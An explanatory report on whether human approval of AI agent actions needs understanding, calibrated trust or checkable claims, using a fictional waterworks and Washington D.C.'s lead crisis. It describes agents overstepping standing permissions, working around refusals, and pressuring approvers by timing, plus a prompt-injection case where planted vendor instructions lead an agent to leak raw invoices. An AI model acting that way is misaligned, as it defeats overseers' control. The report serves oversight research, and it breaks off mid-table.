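# Whether human approval of an AI's action needs understanding, trust or checkable claims

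## Approval, authorization and ratification

Human approval of AI actions means stopping an AI system before it does something with consequences and asking a person to allow or refuse it. This became a practical matter once language models began to send emails, edit files, run programs and spend money on people's behalf. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, gives a typical example. Before a coding agent runs a command or submits a job, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for an answer. Reading logs and editing files inside the user's own project folders need no approval. Writing elsewhere in the user's home directory always does, because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

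A user who knows the system can usually read such a command and see what it will do. But agents increasingly ask people to approve things they cannot understand, and it is unclear what their approval must then be based on.

### The waterworks

In an invented example used throughout, an AI agent runs a town's waterworks. It asks the manager to approve switching the disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine (a compound of chlorine and ammonia) and supports the request with a 400-page analysis. The manager is good at her job, but she is not a corrosion chemist and cannot follow the analysis.

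According to the proposal, the town's lead pipes passed a corrosion test and the town can reverse the change within 48 hours. If either claim is false, she should say no. Even if both are true, she still has a decision to make, because chloramine leaves fewer harmful by-products in everyone's water but brings a small risk of lead to a few homes. This is a value trade-off, a choice between goods or risks that agreement on the facts doesn't settle.

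The town is fictional, but Washington, D.C. made the same change in November 2000. The change cut by-products by an estimated 47 percent on average, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*. High levels of chlorine had formed an insoluble scale inside the city's lead pipes, and the switch to chloramine unintentionally caused the lead in that scale to begin dissolving. *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results*, from the utility DC Water, shows lead above the federal action level of 15 parts per billion in more than a tenth of household samples from June 2002 to December 2004.

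Washington also shows that a change that is "reversible in 48 hours" may do harm for much longer if nobody notices the problem or if going back has risks of its own. Switching the chemical back is easy. DC Water's *Washington Aqueduct Announces Temporary Disinfectant Change* (2010) describes a temporary return to chlorine as standard practice, and during one such return in spring 2004, lead at some monitored homes was up to ten times lower. The EPA still advised against a quick permanent return because it might reduce lead in some homes but raise cancer risk across the whole service area. WashU's *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants* (2020) reports that lead levels stayed elevated for four years while scientists found the cause and put a remedy in place.

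The *agent* is the AI system that proposes an action and will carry it out if it is approved. The *overseer* is the person the agent asks to approve or reject the action, here the manager. "Approver" means the same person where only the act of approving matters.

The third term, *authorization*, has an established meaning in computer security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization settles whether the rules and the delegated powers allow that request. The paper treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should be traceable. This report uses a slightly stricter sense, in which authorization is a yes that both gives the agent permission it did not have and expresses the overseer's own decision.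 A computer can confirm the permission by looking up a record, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the decision was the overseer's own.

*Ratification* is a yes that only endorses what the agent has in effect already decided. Lawyers use the word differently, and their usage is useful here because they have thought hard about how much a person must know before her yes counts.

### Authority before the act, ratification after it

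The law of agency governs agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals, as a broker acts for a client. American courts often take their rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants it done. The authority must therefore precede the act. The principal can revoke that authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice.

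In ratification, the agent acts without authority, the principal assents afterwards, and the law treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. *Ratification*, by DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, compares how much the principal has to know when consenting in advance and when ratifying. Advance consent may cover everything the agent does for the principal, without approval of each deal. Ratification is near the demanding end of the range. The principal must know all the material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable person, or to this particular principal, in deciding whether to assent. It must also be clear which conduct the principal is adopting.

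DeMott illustrates this with a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court declined to find ratification without examining the facts further, since nothing the client signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the lawyer's deal.

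Someone unaware of the material facts generally does not ratify an act, but there is an important exception that is close to the waterworks manager's case. In *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a company that owned defaulted student loans. Debt collectors had allegedly made illegal automated calls to recover them. The company's audits had noted improper practices, and it kept taking the payments. The majority held that a reasonable jury could find ratification even without full knowledge, if the company had "ratified with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". One judge dissented, seeing no real dispute of fact on the point. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction last revised in March 2025, appears stricter. It requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events" and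 contains no exception for willful ignorance.

Suppose the agent changed the town's disinfectant last night and the manager approves the change this morning. Her approval does not bind her if she doesn't know that the town has lead pipes and has no reason to ask. But it may well bind her if she approves knowing that she has not understood the 400 pages. The manager in the example does know this, so pleading ignorance would not help her much.

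Agency law applies here only by analogy, because a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in law, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a legal textbook. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) agrees that AI agents are not legal agents but finds that the reasons behind some agency rules may apply to them more strongly. One such rule bars agents from appointing sub-agents without authority, and an AI agent can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them.

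The legal rules also address a narrower question than this report does, which is who bears the consequences of an act. They can bind a person to a decision she did not really make.

From here on, then, "ratification" has nothing to do with whether the yes comes before or after the act. It means that the agent had in effect already decided. Suppose the waterworks agent has let the chlorine stock run down and booked the ammonia delivery, so that a no would leave the town without safe water on Friday. The manager says yes on Wednesday. In law this is authority given in advance. In the sense used here it is ratification, because the agent left her nothing to decide. DeMott describes a similar predicament in the legal setting, where a principal may adopt an unauthorized act only to avoid a greater loss; American law then does not let the agent off the hook. Ratification can also come about more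 quietly, for instance when a manager signs whatever ends in a confident recommendation. (In Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, "ratify" also covers approving an action, or a whole rule for actions, beforehand. That usage does not apply here either.)

### The two jobs of an approval

An approval can catch errors and give permission. People confuse these two functions because one click may do both, but either can succeed while the other fails.

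Checking a proposal for errors does not authorize anyone to carry it out. A retired corrosion engineer goes through all 400 pages and finds every step correct. The proposal is sound as far as anyone can tell, but the agent still may not touch the dosing equipment, because the engineer has no right to approve the proposal for the town. Armesto and Kolb give briefer cases of the same kind, such as a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it, or a security agent that correctly identifies a compromised computer but may not delete its data. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce documents, designs and other artifacts, concludes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make.

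Washington, D.C., in 2000 is the reverse case. The responsible officials switched disinfectants, with the EPA's approval, to comply with a federal rule on by-products. The switch was properly authorized, but the approval did not catch the failure to foresee what the loss of chlorine would do to the scale in the pipes.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing permission from information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which an AI model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent lacks a fact if it has to ask which of two identically named files the user means, but even an agent that knows every fact may lack permission to delete a file permanently. In a follow-up, models carried out tasks with simulated tools and received the same plain instruction to go ahead whenever they stopped to ask. That reply resolved simple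 permission questions 97.5 percent of the time, but it was far less reliable when the question also asked for information. This is unsurprising, since a yes does not tell the agent which file to use.

People also blur the distinction. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer-science students, agreed more on whether a model should stop (0.54) than on why (0.44), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With so few annotators, the gap is only suggestive. More worryingly, the question may not reach a person at all, because every model stopped to ask less often when it had to do the task than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent.

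Separating error-checking from permission matters because the town may be able to delegate the first without the second. If software becomes better than the manager at finding mistakes in corrosion studies, the town can hand error-checking to the software, and probably should. She may be doing that job badly anyway, given what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", the habit of clicking yes by reflex when prompts come too often. But being better at finding mistakes does not give the software the right to decide what risks the town's residents should run.

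Permission also depends partly on what the manager knows. If the corrosion test failed and the agent reported a pass, she said yes to a change that she wrongly believed was safe for the pipes. Her yes has to be connected in some way to the action and its merits, and there are three main candidates for that connection.

### Comprehension, calibrated trust and decisive claims

*Comprehension* is the overseer's grasp of what the action is, why the agent proposes it, what may follow and what else could be done. The best initial reason to require it is that a recorded yes proves little. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical work on authorization, lists questions such a record leaves open, including whether the person had the relevant information, was competent to judge it and had acceptable options. An institution can hold a valid vote after manipulating the agenda, and a model can steer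 a person's preference by shaping the answers on offer. Comprehension is a defence against such manipulation. A manager who understands how chlorine protects lead pipes will ask about orthophosphate, the additive Washington adopted in 2004 to coat its pipes, even if the agent never mentions it, while one who doesn't can only choose among the options the agent presents. For similar reasons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, says reviewers need competence as well as adequate information, time and a practical ability to refuse.

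*Calibrated trust* is reliance on the agent that rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on this kind of decision. On this view, the manager can leave most of the 400 pages unread and look at how the agent's past proposals turned out. She relies on it more for pump schedules, which it has handled well for years, than for a change of disinfectant, which it has never made. One argument for trust is that people already authorize one another this way and the law lets them. DeMott notes that a principal's advance consent can be general. Under the Restatement, even an agent who has a conflict of interest and must disclose the material facts to get consent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated she does not wish to know. A town hires an engineer because the council cannot do the engineering. If valid approval always required the principal to understand the act, delegation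 would be much less useful, especially where the agent's skill most exceeds the principal's.

A *decisive claim* is one that, if false, means the overseer should not approve the action. Under the third candidate, the manager checks only these few claims, not the rest of the analysis. She gets the corrosion results directly from the laboratory and has her operators rehearse the switch back to chlorine. The advantage is that checking a particular statement is often far easier than following the whole argument around it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design for AI agents, draws a related lesson from research on how people rely on automation. It argues that an aid should make a conclusion easier to verify, whereas a bare assertion gives the person nothing to check. Regulators have worked in roughly this way. When Washington later planned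 further changes to its disinfection, the EPA's regional office examined the possible effects on the treatment that keeps lead out of the water and concluded that the changes should not disrupt it. DC Water's *DC WASA is Notified of Change in Water Treatment Disinfection* adds that the utilities would test that conclusion by monitoring the system more closely for 18 months after the change.

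## How much an approval can reveal

Comprehension, calibrated trust and checked claims are all ways of making the manager's approval depend on the merits of the agent's proposals. If one of them works, her record should show that she approves good proposals more often than bad ones. The degree to which an overseer does this is her *discrimination*. It can be measured much as doctors measure the accuracy of a blood test, by comparing how often the result is positive in people with the disease and in people without it.

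Call a proposal good if, given the facts, the manager should approve it, and bad otherwise. Her likelihood ratio is

P(yes | good) / P(yes | bad)

A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by the chance that she approves a good proposal divided by the chance that she approves a bad one. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

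Suppose nine in ten of the waterworks agent's proposals are good, so the odds that any one of them is good are 9 to 1 before review. If a manager approves 90 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the bad ones, her ratio is 3, and her approval raises the odds to 27 to 1. If she instead approves 95 percent of both kinds, her ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The town then learns nothing about the proposal from her approval, however long she spent reviewing it.

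A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean a low ratio. If 95 percent of proposals are good and a manager rejects exactly the other 5 percent, she makes no mistakes but approves just as often as the manager who learns nothing. Telling the two apart requires knowing which proposals were bad, and nobody knows that in ordinary work.

### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

A manager can have a poor ratio because she cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, or because she can tell but approves nearly everything anyway. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates these two problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

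The theory supposes that each proposal leaves the overseer with some overall impression of how sound it is. Good proposals make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and she approves whatever falls above a certain line. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line. With H for the share of good proposals she approves and F for the share of bad ones,

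d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A negative c means she is inclined to approve.

Suppose an eager manager approves 84 percent of good proposals and 50 percent of bad ones, while a strict manager approves 50 percent of good proposals and 16 percent of bad ones. Both have a d′ of 1, so they are equally able to tell good from bad. But the eager manager's approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by about 1.7, and the strict manager's by about 3. The strict manager's approvals are more informative, but half of the good proposals are rejected. The eager manager's refusals are more informative, because they multiply the odds that a proposal is bad by about 3, compared with about 1.7 for the strict manager's.

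The way an AI system presents its advice can shift a person's decision threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. A control group worked alone. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One of these groups got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without any recommendation.

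Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale, while the group without recommendations stayed close to the control group. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed. Word puzzles are very different from corrosion chemistry, so this is only weak evidence about the waterworks. Still, it suggests that the manager's expertise might not protect her from being swayed by an agent's confident recommendation.

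More material from the agent could also make an overseer less willing to approve its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, hypothesizes that a detailed record of an AI's work gives the overseer more claims to confirm, and that an overseer that cannot confirm them all will reject correct work.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, an AI company, has run a large experiment of this kind on Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated,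 but not on which behavior.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved safe commands, so their likelihood ratio is unknown. (The study of approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* did test unsafe and legitimate requests alike.) But the ratio has a ceiling. The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, and they cannot have approved more than 100 percent of the safe ones, so

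P(yes | safe) / P(yes | dangerous) ≤ 1 / 0.864 ≈ 1.16

If 99 in 100 commands are safe, an approval at this ratio lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 116. After 50 prompts, the highest possible ratio falls to about 1.05.

A refusal was probably more informative than an approval. In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers likewise refused about 3 percent of safe commands, a refusal multiplied the odds of danger by about 4.5. Their d′ would then be nearly 0.8, which means they could partly tell safe commands from dangerous ones but set such a low bar for approval that they approved almost everything. These figures are rough because the assumption combines data from two different groups of people.

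Anthropic also compared the testers with the automated check command by command, and its figures imply the following counts.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5 percent. Adding the testers' decisions to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. However, people might look harder at each prompt if they saw fewer of them.

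There are several reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably be harder to catch. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17 to 5 percent. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team subscribers.

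Evidence from outside the company is less precise but points to the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions went through automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code is inside it.

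What the agent asks about seems to matter too. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. These figures don't show how well users tell good plans from bad ones, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. Still, users of the same product say no far more often when it asks about something they can read and have opinions about.

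### Formal and real authority

Careless clicking is part of the problem, but an overseer can also have good reasons to accept what she has not checked. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this with a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate). They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her agent, but she will choose not to if the agent is much better informed and their interests are close enough.

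In the model, the two face several projects that look identical at first. Some would be so costly that neither party would pick one blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability through effort. An informed principal picks her own favorite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favorite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

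E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own effort.

Suppose the waterworks manager is informed with probability 0.1 and her agent with probability 0.9. She decides in 10 percent of cases, the agent decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, and in the other 9 percent neither has anything to propose. She has formal authority in every case. If α is 0.8 and her favorite project is worth 100, it is sensible for her to accept the agent's proposals. She then gets 10 + 64.8 = 74.8 on average, before the cost of her effort, compared with 10 if she refused everything she had not understood.

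The manager may also check less as the agent improves, even if she is not lazy or tired, because she has less to gain from checking. In the model, her gain from a higher chance of being informed is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α still at 0.8, that quantity is 60 when the agent is informed half of the time and 28 when it is informed 90 percent of the time.

Overload and urgency add to the agent's real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with little time investigates only briefly and is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal. They also suggest, without a formal model, that an agent might delay proposing a project the principal would dislike. A waterworks agent that asks on Wednesday for a switch the town needs by Friday gains real authority this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

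All this depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's favorite project is no worse for the principal than doing nothing. That assumption fails for a proposal that could put lead in drinking water. If a good proposal would gain the town 100 and a bad one would lose it 400, a manager who knows nothing more should accept only if over 80 percent of such proposals are good. Aghion and Tirole point out that when a project could do harm and the agent can prove facts to the principal, even an uninformed principal has some power, because she can withhold approval until the agent discloses information that rules out the harmful project. This is close to checking a decisive claim. It protects her from the worst project, but the agent still chooses among the rest.

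Counting rejections will not reliably show who has real authority either, because an agent that expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A manager who always says yes may be a rubber stamp, or her agent may have learned what she won't accept.

Companies try to limit the power of whoever makes proposals by dividing up the steps of a decision. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) list four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They define ratification as choosing which proposals to carry out, which can be a real decision or a formality. They argue that organizations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences survive by separating initiation and implementation from ratification and monitoring.

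The waterworks agent will not drink the water or pay for new pipes, so on this reasoning it can propose the switch and carry it out, but others should decide whether to make it and should measure the result. If the agent also writes the reports on lead levels, the manager keeps only one of the four steps, the decision, and the 81 percent in the example shows how little that step may amount to. Fama and Jensen add that in complex organizations the knowledge needed for control is spread among many people, so control has to be spread too. For the town, that might mean giving the laboratory and the plant's operators a formal part in the decision.

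### Planting flawed proposals

A more direct test of whether an overseer is really deciding is to plant bad proposals and count how many she rejects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommends this for companies that build the most advanced AI. The report describes how these companies are handing research, and the review of that research, to their own AI agents, while people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

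Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people and how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions. A low rate could mean that staff are rubber-stamping, and a trial they cite gives some reason to expect one. In that trial, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their agent had secretly been assigned to favor. Apollo has already planted failures to test automated checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back up such checks.

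*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar procedure called "habituation testing", in which the system blocks the planted action before it takes effect. The paper proposes testing because an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its official settings indicate.

For years, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers in the United States, has projected fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners are supposed to spot them and call for a search. Clinical laboratories must similarly process samples without being told the known results.

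*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that results from the airport X-ray tests were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA had not analyzed the results it did have for national trends. In a separate program, role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, and the TSA concluded in 2015 that the program's earlier pass rates were probably too high. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete X-ray results as implemented.

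Pistillo and colleagues expect that in AI companies, too, tests with planted flaws will make overseers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. An overseer who rejects everything catches every planted flaw, so the test must also record how often she rejects sound proposals. The test needs a fair number of cases as well. If an overseer catches 7 of 10 planted flaws, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a week can be tested on plenty of planted flaws, but a waterworks manager may consider a change of disinfectant only once in her career.

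Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor could use a checklist, which is cheaper than testing, to check whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. But an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss the errors that matter. Testing whether overseers catch errors gives better evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests as systems and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using such tests where a checklist doesn't settle whether oversight is effective.

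They also note that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. The waterworks has the same problem. A tester can slip a false corrosion result into the 400 pages and see whether the manager notices, but can't plant a similar error in the trade-off between by-products and lead, because that depends on values.

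### Detection without permission

Software may well become the better detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. On those figures, passing the check multiplied the odds that an action was safe by almost 6. That is far above the testers' ceiling of 1.16 in the August study, although the commands were different.

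However, the check only looks for permission that the user has already given. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly recognized the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, but that request did not include permission to overwrite the code's history.

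Software practitioners seem to think of permission similarly. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared about whether an action matched what they had wanted, as well as whether the rules allowed it.

Even if a filter caught every false corrosion result, the town would still have a sound proposal that nobody entitled to decide had approved. It was in the same position after the retired engineer checked all 400 pages.

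## What exactly has been approved

When the person entitled to decide approves an action, it can still be unclear what she has approved. Suppose a waterworks manager approves "switching the disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine". The same act can also be described as "dosing the town's water with ammonia" or, as it turned out in Washington, "dissolving the lead scale inside the pipes". The manager may have had only the first description in mind.

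### The opacity of consent

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), draws a strong conclusion from this. Her argument has three premises:

1. Consent is a propositional attitude, like belief or hope. Its object is a statement describing an action, and no description includes everything about the action.
2. A person can consent to one statement without consenting to another that follows from it. If A entails B but she doesn't see that it does, she may consent to A and not to B.
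3. Causes work the same way. If C causes D but she doesn't know it, she may consent to C and not to D, however well others know the connection.

Someone who consents to an action does not thereby consent to what it entails or causes, even when the link is certain. O'Neill calls consent "opaque" for this reason. Her example is Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right.

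Switching to chloramine requires using ammonia. If the manager doesn't know that, she has not consented to it. The officials in Washington did not foresee that lead would dissolve, so they did not consent to that either.

However, the argument applies only to links that the person fails to see. The agent has told the manager that the switch puts a few homes at a small risk of lead exposure, so she can't approve the switch without also consenting to that risk. But her consent may not extend to anything else that follows from the 400 pages she couldn't understand.

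Giving the manager more detail helps only up to a point. O'Neill observes that anyone can always add to a description, so wholly specific consent is impossible, and that too much detail is more than a reader can take in. The agent also can't treat the manager's failure to object to page 212 as agreement. O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that silence may mean only that someone did not notice or understand.

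One could reply that people answer for the foreseeable consequences of what they agree to. American law on injuries goes further. *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, quotes a general rule that consent to someone's conduct is effective for all its consequences. But the consent does not cover unexpected harm if the person consented because of a substantial mistake about the harm to expect, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation.

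This reply is compatible with O'Neill's argument, because what a person has in mind when she consents need not match what her consent permits (Manson 2018, *The Scope of Consent*). The manager's approval may permit ammonia deliveries she never thought about, and the residents may fairly blame her for harm she should have foreseen. But authorization also requires a decision of her own, and she made none about things she did not see. The legal rule also concerns people who accept a risk to themselves, whereas the manager is accepting one on behalf of a town.

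Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that the two sides must agree on how consent changes what each may do to the other. A patient who lets a doctor "draw" his blood, thinking she wants to sketch it, has not consented to a needle. But the two sides don't have to imagine the same details. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, the reader understands the message even if he imagines the wrong car. Likewise, the manager doesn't need to picture the dosing pumps correctly. But if she thinks "changing the disinfectant" means buying another brand of chlorine, the agent has no permission to add ammonia.

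### Steps, plans, goals and standing permissions

An agent can ask for approval at several levels, and each leaves something different out of view.

Approval of a *step* covers one act, such as starting the ammonia pump at six on Thursday morning. The manager knows what will happen next but may not know what it will lead to. Approval of a *plan* covers a sequence, such as starting the pump, sampling the taps and going back to chlorine if lead rises. She can see how the steps fit together, though not every detail of each. Approval of a *goal*, such as halving the by-products, specifies a result and lets the agent choose how to achieve it, so she knows the intended result but not the actions that will produce it. A *standing permission* covers a class of future acts within limits. For example, the agent might be allowed to adjust chlorine doses within a set range without asking, but never to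 change the chemical.

Software practitioners run into trouble when an agent treats permission at one level as permission at another. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent stayed within its standing permission but went beyond the goal. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 67.3 percent were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

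A refusal also needs a description of what it covers. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Refusing to let an agent read a password file might mean "leave that file alone" or "do nothing that requires the password".

An experiment by Yan, summarized in *Let the Agent Do It?*, suggests that replacing hundreds of small approvals with a few standing permissions is hard to do well. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their standing rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They then explicitly approved most of the overreaching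 actions. Plans may be a better unit of approval, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than single requests.

### Approving without reading

In the practitioners' survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default (answers could overlap). Some look at one detail, most often the file name (31.8 percent). A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care, so the true figures may be worse. These habits make it risky for software to treat a long run of approvals as standing permission, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

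Contract law has long dealt with people who agree to things they have not read. Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), trace the usual American approach to the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In Llewellyn's account, a customer who signs a printed form specifically assents to the few terms the parties bargained over and to the general type of deal. He wrote that "there is no assent at all" to the particular terms in the fine print. The customer instead gives a "blanket assent" to any terms on the form that are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the bargained ones.

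Courts enforce the limits in several ways. One rule removes a term from the agreement if the business had reason to believe that the customer would not have signed had he known about it. A related doctrine protects what a customer could reasonably expect. Hillman and Rachlinski give the example of a burglary policy whose small print covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building. A policyholder could still collect if the burglar left no such marks.

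The manager and the agent have in effect bargained over the chloramine, the corrosion test and the 48-hour rollback. On Llewellyn's model, her approval also covers pump settings she never read, but not a line on page 288 that suspends lead sampling for six months, because the agent has good reason to believe she would refuse if she saw it.

But blanket assent is harder to justify at the waterworks than in a shop. Hillman and Rachlinski argue that people can sensibly leave a printed form unread, partly because terms are much the same across an industry, sellers have reputations to protect and courts may strike the worst clauses. Even so, a seller can attract customers with a good price and make the money back through terms they ignore. The agent wrote its 400 pages for one town, and no other customer has used them. A court can also refuse to enforce a clause years later, but it can't undo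 residents' exposure to lead in their drinking water.

Meiklejohn (1994), in *Castles in the Air*, objects that blanket assent lacks empirical support, although it is intuitively appealing for standardized deals between bureaucracies. The objection matters less if blanket assent is a rule about which terms are fair to enforce, rather than a claim about what customers think. The town could then use the rule to determine how far the manager's permission extends, but the rule would add nothing to what she decided.

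### Harmless steps and a forbidden whole

Sometimes even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

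The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. "Send report.csv to the auditor" is a true description of the action, but so is "send the auditor the raw invoices", which the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because people can detect it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. The waterworks agent could cause one without any planted instructions. On Monday it gets approval to sample for lead less often during the winter, and on Thursday for chloramine. Each request looks reasonable, but together they let lead rise while few samples are being taken to detect it.

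Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement just above the buttons. In the invoice case, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. They still had to judge whether that was allowed.

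| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
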